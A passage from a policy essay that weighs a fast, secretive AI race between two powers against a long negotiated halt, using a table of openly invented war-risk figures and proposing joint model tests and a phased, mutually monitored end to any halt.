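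The race has also become less transparent than Kreps assumed. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their strongest models to themselves, so a rival can no longer judge their progress from the models it can buy. In 2025 Kreps also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which now looks much too slow. If the race is both fast and secret, governments may have to make their most important decisions when they have the least information.

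Kreps still raises a serious problem for a long halt. Even a small annual risk of war adds up over decades. The table uses invented figures to compare a race that soon ends the uncertainty with longer periods of lower risk.

| | Years of uncertainty | Risk of war each year | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick race | 2 | 4% | 8% |
| Slow race | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| Halt with weak inspections | 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
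| Halt with good inspections | 20 | 0.2% | 4% |

On these figures, a 20-year halt is safer than the quick race only if it keeps the yearly risk below about 0.4 per cent, a tenth of the race's. The comparison leaves out any danger after someone wins the race, which favours racing. If the loser still had nuclear weapons and expected the winner to dominate it, the most dangerous years might come afterwards. The comparison also leaves out what happens when a halt ends, which favours a halt. Both countries might then start racing with better chips and less knowledge of each other's abilities than they had before.

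A long halt would therefore have to make the two countries steadily more certain about each other. Counting chips alone would not remove the uncertainty about existing models that Kreps describes, so joint tests of those models would matter too. The agreement should also specify how it could end. For example, the two governments could allow slightly larger training runs at the same time, after each had shown that it could monitor the other at that level. Neither would then have to guess when the other was about to resume.
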